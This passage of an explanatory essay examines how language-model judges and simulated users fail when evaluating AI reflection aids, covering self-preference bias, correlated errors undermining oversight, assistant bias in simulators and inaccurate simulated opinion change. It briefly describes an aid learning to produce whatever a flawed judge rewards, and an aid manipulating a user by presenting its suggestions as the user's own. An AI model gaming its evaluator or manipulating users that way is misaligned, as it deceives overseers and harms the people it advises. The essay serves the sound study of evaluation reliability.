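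The most obvious precaution is therefore to avoid using the same model or family for both roles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest when a model, or a close relative, evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the dependence, but it is hard to know by how much. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for judging, but warn that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping text. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of it two models share.

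An aid and a judge with no common history can also become dependent if the developer trains the aid on the judge's scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the system learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. The dependence can grow with every round of training. A developer who scores twenty versions of an aid with a simulated Ruth and releases the highest-scoring one has begun the same process by selection.

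Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when a search system uses the same tool that judges it. They took the systems entered in a 2024 research competition and applied Umbrela, a language-model tool that rates how relevant a document is to a query. Reordering each system's results by these ratings improved them, according to human assessors. But when Umbrela was also used to score the reordered results, its scores differed from the human assessments on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human assessors.

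Umbrela's ratings had improved the systems, but its scores had become a less reliable measure of their quality. The same could happen with a simulated Ruth. Her criticisms might help a developer improve an aid, but her approval of the revised version would then be weaker evidence that it had really improved.

### What a pass is worth

Philosophers have studied a stricter form of this problem. William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that depend on that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives his example of sense perception. Someone might try to show that perception is reliable by listing past perceptions and finding that most were true, but they would have to use perception again to check each one.

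Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is reliable. But he objected that it does not help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because a crystal-ball gazer could use the ball to confirm the ball's record.

Jonathan Vogel illustrates the fault with a driver named Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, though she has never checked whether it is. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes the reading and then relies on it to note how much fuel is in the tank. The two always match, so after many readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. A developer would do something similar by counting every conversation the simulated Ruth approves of as one that helped, then citing the match between approval and help as evidence that the simulation is accurate.

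*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses Stewart Cohen's problem of easy knowledge, which involves a shorter chain of reasoning. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. But a white table under red lights would look the same. A judge could make the same mistake by reasoning that a conversation reads as honest, so it is honest, so it is not manipulation that reads as honest.

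Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that if an investigation cannot count against a claim, it cannot support the claim either. He calls this a no-lose investigation. In his example, a king tries to check a rumor that a jester is a ladies' man by ordering him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has them and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so even if they happen to be true, they give him no good reason to believe the rumor.

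Simulated judges are usually better than that, because they can disapprove. How much a pass is worth depends on how often a bad aid would also get one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer starts with a confidence of 0.5 that an aid is good, and that a good aid has a 0.9 chance of passing. If a bad aid passes with probability $b$, the developer's confidence after a pass should be

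$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+b\times0.5}.$$

| Share of bad aids that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If bad aids pass 90% of the time, as good ones do, the developer learns nothing from the result. If bad aids pass 80% of the time, a pass barely raises the developer's confidence that an aid is good, but a fail still lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33. A judge that overlooks many of an aid's faults can therefore be more useful for rejecting versions than for approving them.

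The same judge can also belong in different rows for different faults. It might pass only 20% of aids that get the cost of care wrong, but 80% of those that play on guilt. A single overall accuracy figure would not show this difference. Developers cannot work out these pass rates from the judge's own scores, so they need another source, such as human judgements or aids already known to be bad.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when language models both generate and evaluate, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration of the judge can fix this. The argument is right about a judge supported only by its own verdicts or those of similar models, but it goes too far if calibration means comparing the judge with people. If human checks showed that the judge passed 90% of good aids and 20% of comparable bad ones,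 a pass would be evidence that an aid was good, however similar the two models were. Umbrela's success in improving the search results is also evidence against the paper's claim, since human assessors confirmed that its ratings contained useful information.

### Coherence as evidence

A defender of simulated judges could say that some circularity is a normal part of reflection. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Norman Daniels's "wide" version also includes background theories, such as theories about psychology or society. On this view, the simulated Ruth can usefully check whether the decision to resign fits what Ruth believes about duty, money and her father's wishes. A contradiction would be worth knowing about even if the model that found it had also advised her.

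Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends the method for aligning language models and reviews two standard objections: people may end up with a more consistent version of the prejudices they started with, and different people may reach different but equally coherent positions. The usual answer to the first is that background theories should have support that does not depend on the moral judgements they are meant to test. When one model supplies Ruth's judgements, the principles and the theories, it is hard to say where that independent support would come from.

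The best case for coherence is that it can sometimes reveal errors that a direct judgement misses. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define coherence by how well a model can predict a set of answers from one another. If $a_1,\ldots,a_n$ are answers to different questions, their coherence is

$$\chi=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_k\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}),$$

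where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns. In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% have mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first pair is more coherent, at −1.74 against −2.51, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, along with solutions designed to be wrong but convincing. They used a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to score them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when each was scored separately by how probable the model rated it, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much more predictable solutions to related problems became when taken together. In another experiment, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised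 its answers to school mathematics problems to fit its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% without anyone giving it correct answers during the process.

These results show that one model can catch more by comparing answers than by judging them one at a time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to information about the world that the model already learned in training, which making its answers consistent brings out. They call the experiments preliminary. They also found that coherence tracked quality less well under models tuned to human preferences than under models trained only to predict text, which matters because developers usually use preference-tuned chatbots as judges.

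A more basic difference between Ruth's decision and a mathematics problem is that a true solution has to fit with other mathematical truths, while staying at work and resigning might both fit well with the rest of her values. The manipulative conversation might even make her views more coherent, by leading her to see every hour at the office as a small betrayal of her father. If the aid and the judge learned similar ideas about what a loving daughter does, both would find that account convincing. Qiu and colleagues discuss the worry that coherence might favor a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that prior training rules out most of these, but leave open whether it is enough to single out one best equilibrium.

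### Are human judges any better?

People also share biases with the things they judge. Ruth's sister may have grown up with the same ideas about what daughters owe their fathers, so she might find the guilt-laden conversation just as moving. Cheng and colleagues' participants did not notice the sycophantic model's bias. Because language models learn from human writing and ratings, a human judge is not fully independent of the aid.

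Alston's argument gives this reply a philosophical basis. He held that nobody can show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without using it at some point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anyone who insists on proof of a source's reliability before trusting it risks having no knowledge at all, because the proof has to come from a source that also needs proof. A rule that disqualified judges for any circularity would also disqualify human judges.

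That is a good reason not to treat human approval as proof, but it does not make human and simulated judges interchangeable. People differ, and a researcher can recruit some who do not share Ruth's background or ideas about family duty. Ten thousand runs of one model offer much less variety. Dietz and colleagues warn that language-model judges tend to reinforce dominant perspectives, and that giving them different personas has proved a limited remedy.

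Ruth's own answer can also be used to check the simulation, because the simulation is meant to predict her view. If she and the simulated Ruth consider the same facts for the same length of time and reach different conclusions, the prediction was wrong. She may still be mistaken about what is good for her, especially if the aid has manipulated her, so her answer could be a poor final verdict on the aid even when it shows that the simulation is inaccurate.

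## Shared preferences for style and wording

Suppose an aid writes a summary after three weeks with Ruth. One paragraph covers her duty to her father, the next covers her independence, and a closing line says that both matter. Ruth had already said all of this, so her thinking has not advanced. A simulated judge may still score the summary as deep reflection because it resembles what the judging model would have written. This is an inference from experiments on tasks such as news summaries, exam questions and medical advice, none of which tested a reflection aid.

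Researchers have suggested several reasons why a model would overrate text like its own. It might recognize its own writing, or favor any text it finds predictable. It might also favor features such as length, headings and balanced phrasing, whoever wrote the text. The reason matters to a developer because self-recognition would mainly benefit aids built on the judge's own model, while a preference for predictable or well-structured text could benefit almost any chatbot.

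### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognize and favor their own writing. Each model summarized news articles, then compared its summaries with those of the other models and of people, with no labels showing who wrote each one. All three favored their own. Asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 answered correctly 73.5% of the time. The paper uses "self" only for the model that produced a text, and does not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

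The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and the better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favored them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored whichever summary was labeled with their own name, even when the researchers swapped the labels. But the study did not compare the models' choices with human ones, so the models may have preferred their own summaries partly because those summaries were better.

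Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%) when they preferred its own reply, but in only 118 of 278 (42%) when they preferred the other model's.

Their explanation was familiarity. A text's perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts it:

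$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ words or word fragments and $P$ is the probability that the model gives it. Predictable text has low perplexity. Most of the six older open models in this part of the study favored low-perplexity replies, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of them it made little difference whether the reply was their own. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

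Later work suggests that familiarity explains only part of the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that a judge's choices between answers in different languages correlated only weakly with perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was related more to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity.

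If familiarity does play a part, it could distort Ruth's case by favoring a sentence that a model can easily predict, such as "both of these things matter to you", over what her father said when she finally asked him what he wanted. His answer is harder to predict, but it is the part that would show she had learned something.

### Style, length and balance

A judge can favor text from a related model without recognizing it. Li and colleagues asked each judge in their leakage experiments to identify answers from its own "students", the smaller models trained on its output. The judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the models behind them.

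To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They then measured again how strongly each pair of judges favored their own students.

| What the rewriting removed | Leakage, GPT and Gemini | Leakage, Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
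| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format mattered more than word choice. But the rewriting model has its own style, so the experiment replaced one style with another rather than removing style altogether.

Leakage also depended on how the student learned from the larger model. It averaged 5.2% when the student trained on the larger model's preferences between pairs of answers, far less than when it trained on the answers themselves. There was no leakage (−2.7%) when the student only saw four sample answers in its prompt.

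Li and colleagues did not test balanced phrasing separately. The closest evidence is one example from Wataoka and colleagues, in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 simply gave one. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows how a judge might reward a cautious preamble that people find unnecessary.

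### Favoritism or real quality

A model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions with verifiable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, when the largest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when the other model had solved the problem, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also describes judges that can recognize quality yet consistently favor their own output.

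Even the 86% may not be favoritism. A problem that is too hard for a model to solve may also be too hard for it to judge, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases where judge $J$ had given a worse answer than a reference model $R$, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model, $K$. The excess preference on a question is

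$$\text{excess}=P(J\succ R)-P(K\succ R),$$

where $P(A\succ B)$ is the probability that the judge votes for model $A$'s answer over model $B$'s. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about the same.

| Task | Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
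| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Open-ended instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The 2024 finding on news summaries disappeared: GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker summaries. The control removed about 99% of the bias in mathematics but 79% in open-ended instruction following, which is closer to what a reflection aid does. For the instruction-following comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), where a panel of other language models had decided which answers were worse, so any bias the panel shared would remain.

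This correction suggests less favoritism, but it doesn't make the judges more accurate. A judge that votes for bad answers equally often no matter who wrote them has no self-preference by this measure. If a judge mistakes any well-organized summary for insight, it will overrate Ruth's whether or not its own model wrote it, and the developer would find no favoritism but still choose the wrong aid.

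Newer models still favor their own output. Pombal and colleagues had judges check answers against specific criteria one at a time instead of giving an overall mark. On programming problems, GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. The gap persisted in most comparisons between outputs of similar difficulty.

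The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. After correction for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five language models did, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The Llama models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference on the individual criteria. These figures measure differences from the panel's consensus, not from doctors' opinions.

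Judges favored themselves more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, and more on criteria that described a fault than on those that described a merit. Both patterns are worrying for reflection aids, because a question like "Did the AI put emotional pressure on Ruth?" asks about a fault in communication, and a judge may be especially lenient toward its own model when answering it. Clatici's marks also varied with the pairing of models, but there were no human ratings to check whether any model was lenient in this way.

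### A judge from another company

Choosing a judge from a different company should reduce favoritism toward the aid's own model, but it helps less if models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, comparing 71 models in pairs on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

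This agreement was only 2.2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a larger collection of 349 models, the increase was 6.6 points for a shared company and 5 points for accuracy. In both collections, strong models from different companies still made many of the same mistakes.

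The same study included a task with less clear-cut answers, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the human raters, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from the scores of both models being compared, so an unusual human rating would make both look wrong in the same direction.

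Similarity also affects the marks that judges give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it as

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models' answers agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Nine judges then marked other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

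A developer should therefore choose a judge whose mistakes differ from those of the aid's model, and use the companies that made the models only as a rough guide to this. Testing both models on questions with known answers can reveal some of the mistakes they share. But the most accurate models also tend to make the most similar mistakes, so the most independent judge available may be a weak one. These tests can also miss shared values, since two models could make different mistakes in law or chemistry and still have the same ideas about what a daughter owes her father.

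Using several judges helps with favoritism more than with shared error. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference in a test of how well models followed instructions, but did not eliminate it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote wrong. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer.

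If only one of five judges notices that the AI played on Ruth's guilt, a majority vote discards that judge's objection. But disagreement can be useful. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by removing the criteria on which judges disagreed most, and a developer could instead send the conversations on which judges disagree to people.

### The assistant behind the simulated user

So far the judge has been a model giving its own verdict. A model simulating Ruth is supposed to give her verdict, and the prompt might in principle replace the model's tastes with hers. But developers train chat models to be helpful, articulate assistants, and some of that behavior persists when the model plays a user, which researchers call assistant bias.

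*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looked for it in a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The method has four main steps:

1. The researchers selected 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories.
2. The model wrote about each conversation twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. A second model checked that the writing fitted the role, and the researchers discarded what did not.
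3. They ran each piece of writing through the model again and recorded the activations at its first word or word fragment, at a chosen layer of the model.
4. For each conversation, they subtracted the assistant activations from the user activations, then averaged the differences.

In symbols, the role vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(h_\ell(d,\text{user})-h_\ell(d,\text{assistant})\right),$$

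where $D$ is the set of conversations and $h_\ell$ stands for the activations. Both pieces of writing concern the same conversation, so the subtraction removes most of what relates to its topic and leaves what differs between the roles. The researchers could then push the model toward the user role by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it wrote, which is known as steering.

Steering changed the model's style considerably. When asked to write a request for help, the unsteered model produced long, formal messages that scored 1.51 out of 5 for resemblance to a real user's. Strong steering raised the score to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed modestly away from most assistant-like traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

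Realistic style did not guarantee realistic behavior. In a mathematics tutoring test, the researchers had the model play a confused student and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages showing | Real students | Simulated, unsteered | Simulated, strongly steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
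| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The unsteered simulator asked clarifying questions twice as often as real students did and rarely misunderstood anything. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real level but exaggerated doubt and mistakes. It also obscured individual differences when the simulator had a profile of a particular student. Profiles raised overall similarity to the real conversations from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, while steering without a profile raised it only from 2.61 to 2.73.

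In a separate test, activation along the user direction weakened as conversations went on, whatever kind of profile the model had. If that also happens with reflection aids, a simulated Ruth would be most like an assistant near the end of the conversation, when a developer usually asks for her verdict.

Most of these experiments used a single model with nine billion parameters, and language models did most of the scoring. The experiments also measured how simulated users behave, not which replies they reward. It is therefore still an inference, though a plausible one, that a simulated Ruth with an assistant's habits would overrate the tidy summary. She would tend to write in orderly paragraphs, ask sensible questions and cooperate with the aid, perhaps so much that she is too easily persuaded. The real Ruth might find that the same summary only repeats what she said, and end the session.

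## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

A reflection aid is supposed to help people reconsider their opinions, so a simulated person used to test one needs two kinds of accuracy. Static accuracy means that the simulated person holds the same opinions as the real one at a given moment. Dynamic accuracy means that the same fact, argument or conversation changes both people's opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount. A simulated Ruth who started with exactly the real Ruth's opinions but gave in too easily would lack dynamic accuracy, and this would spoil the test.

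A simulator can have static accuracy without dynamic accuracy. Suppose 100 people face Ruth's choice, and a developer simulates each of them. Everyone then reads a leaflet about respite care, which gives family carers regular time off. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Would resign before reading | Would resign after reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 30 | −10 |
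| Simulated people | 40 | 55 | +15 |

A survey taken before people saw the leaflet would not reveal the simulation's error. But a developer who used the simulation to test the leaflet would conclude that it leads people to leave their jobs, when it actually helps some of them keep their jobs. Totals can also hide changes, since a net fall of 10 in the number planning to resign could mean that 25 people decided against resigning and 15 decided to do it. An aid talks to one person at a time, so a simulation that gets the total right may still be wrong about what a particular person, such as Ruth, would decide.

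*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that, in simulated social science experiments, realistic responses were only weakly related to accurate estimates of an intervention's effect. Making the responses more realistic could make those estimates worse. The paper's explanation is that a model can give realistic responses by learning which answers tend to occur together, without learning what changes them. For example, it might learn that people who value family duty tend to favor resigning, but not how a leaflet would affect either opinion.

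### A simulated panel and a real one

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* uses these surveys to check a simulation stage by stage.

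The researchers built 498 agents for each of six language models, using real respondents' records from the first survey. Each agent's prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

The researchers also ran two variations. In the "sealed monologue", each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier words. In the "restated" debate, the first prompt told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken. The table shows what share of those who picked a side favored resuming construction.

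| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue | After restated debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| Range of all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% | 27.9–48.6% | 43.2–53.8% |

Five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel at the start. After the summaries, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen did not differ significantly from the panel, so a developer who checked only at that stage would have passed both. But support for the reactors had fallen in both models, while it had risen slightly in the panel. During the debate that came next, the panel's support hardly changed, but every model ended with a majority for halting construction.

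Agents in the monologues, which never saw another participant's words, finished within nine percentage points of those that had debated, so much of the movement did not depend on anyone else's arguments. The same study found this in debates on other Korean policy questions, where between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds. On six of seven questions, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents ended close together whether they had begun unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split, so the outcome seemed to depend more on the model than on the agents' starting positions.

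About half of the GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides when the prompt did not mention their starting position, but almost none did when it restated that position. A developer could therefore make a simulated Ruth easy to persuade or nearly immovable by leaving out or including a sentence such as "You intend to keep your job," even though that sentence has no effect on how open the real Ruth is to argument.

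The researchers also gave the agents in the reactor simulation an argument against their current position and varied only its source label. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own from its previous turn, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was labeled as coming from "another participant" than when it had no label. If simulated users of reflection aids behave similarly, which the researchers did not test, an aid could gain an outsized influence by presenting its own suggestions as things the user had already said.

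The comparison with the panel has limits. The real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three turns each. Individual answers from the later surveys are not public, so the researchers could compare only totals. The panel's steady 59% also leaves out the undecided, and may hide changes of mind that cancelled out. The models' knowledge of the real outcome does not seem to explain the mismatch, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

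### The same briefing for people and personas

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) measured dynamic accuracy more directly, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. The voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefing materials on five policy areas, including immigration and healthcare. Wali and Tayyab gave five language models a persona for each voter, or for a sample of 100, based on 13 characteristics such as party, age and income. The models answered a question as each persona, then answered it again with the briefing in the prompt but not their earlier answer.

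The differences were clearest on five items about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" think clearly. Answers ran from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility.

| | Average change | Wali and Tayyab's label |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
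| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

All five models failed by this classification. Real voters became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, and three models exaggerated the human change by a factor of five to seven. DeepSeek's personas hardly moved, although their difference from the voters narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction on four of these five items but on only 12 of 47 policy questions, so a test that covered mostly policy would have missed most of the problem.

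Wali and Tayyab's explanation is "self-sycophancy", which they define as the model conforming to its stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information provided. In ordinary sycophancy, the model defers to the user instead. For example, a Republican persona that reads a balanced briefing on immigration may become more hostile to Democrats because the topic alone brings up a stereotype of angry partisans.

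To test this, they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, and both its personas and Gemini's became less hostile by 0.75 points. This fits the idea that political content triggers the stereotype. But the irrelevant articles also changed the personas more than three times as much as a deliberative poll changed real voters, so some of the change in the table may come from adding any long text to the prompt. With the irrelevant articles as the baseline, Gemini's response to the briefing shrinks from −1.36 to −0.61, about three times the human change.

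In another test, the questions named a party, and higher scores meant more hostility. GPT-5.1's personas became harsher about the opposing party (+0.24) and much kinder about their own (−1.09), as a stereotype of partisans would predict. Gemini's became kinder about the opposing party (−0.34) and harsher about their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab call Gemini's pattern favoritism toward one's own party, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The case for self-sycophancy is therefore stronger for GPT-5.1 than for Gemini. Wali and Tayyab also acknowledge that their evidence is behavioral and cannot show what happens inside the models.

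The study does not prove that static accuracy can exist without dynamic accuracy, because the personas' starting opinions were often wrong too. On one item, for example, GPT-5.1's personas began 3.2 points below the voters. The voters had also discussed the issues in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the personas had only the text. Letting the personas talk to one another cut GPT-5.1's reversals from four items to one but raised Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

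### Conclusions and the reasons behind them

Both of those experiments looked at changes in people's answers. But a reflection aid may help Ruth without changing her answer, if her decision ends up fitting her reasons better. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested language models with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure of this kind of fit that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies.

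Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a set of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40 of them, and ranks a few policy options. The statements are called considerations and the rankings are called preferences. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their considerations agree and how closely their preferences agree, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The index depends on the gap between these two correlations:

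$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $C_i$ and $P_i$ are participant $i$'s considerations and preferences, $\rho$ is the correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs.

Suppose Ruth and her sister largely agree about duty, money and their father's independence, with a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of four care arrangements correlate at only 0.2. The gap is 0.6, so their index is $1-2\times0.6=-0.2$. If their rankings also correlate at 0.8 after they talk, the index rises to 1. It would also be 1 if both correlations were −0.4, because the index depends on how closely the sisters' level of agreement about what to do matches their level of agreement about what matters, even if both levels are low.

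Flechtner draws on 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. A third of the runs were controls, in which the agents repeated the survey without a discussion. Discussion raised the index by about 0.029 when the prompt explained the norms of good deliberation, but the 95% interval for the comparison with the controls included zero. In the human assemblies, the index rose by 0.099. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On contested ethical topics, such as a policy on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, the index fell.

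None of this was visible in the quality of the conversation. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, almost the same as the 2.98 for participants in a human deliberative poll. A judge that reads transcripts for signs of thoughtful discussion would have missed the difference.

The agents in the main study had no individual personas, so the study mostly tests how models deliberate as themselves. They began with only about a third of the human groups' diversity of opinion, so they had less disagreement to resolve. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot with personas based on clusters of real survey answers. This raised the starting diversity above the human level, but the index still did not improve (−0.058, not significantly different from zero). Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on preferences did not change. In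 the human groups both rose, and agreement on preferences rose more (0.104, against 0.077 for considerations). With only 60 runs on three topics, the pilot cannot establish a general pattern, but it suggests that a persona can adopt new reasons without reconsidering its preferences. A reflection aid is meant to connect the two.

### When users push back

People also resist what an AI says. They ignore a suggestion, repeat their point or tell the AI it is wrong, and a simulator has to reproduce this to show how a conversation would go. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied this resistance using 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In each one, the AI had either challenged or endorsed a position that the user had stated. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message.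 A language model then judged whether each real or simulated message doubted, disputed or rejected what the AI had said, without knowing who had written it.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

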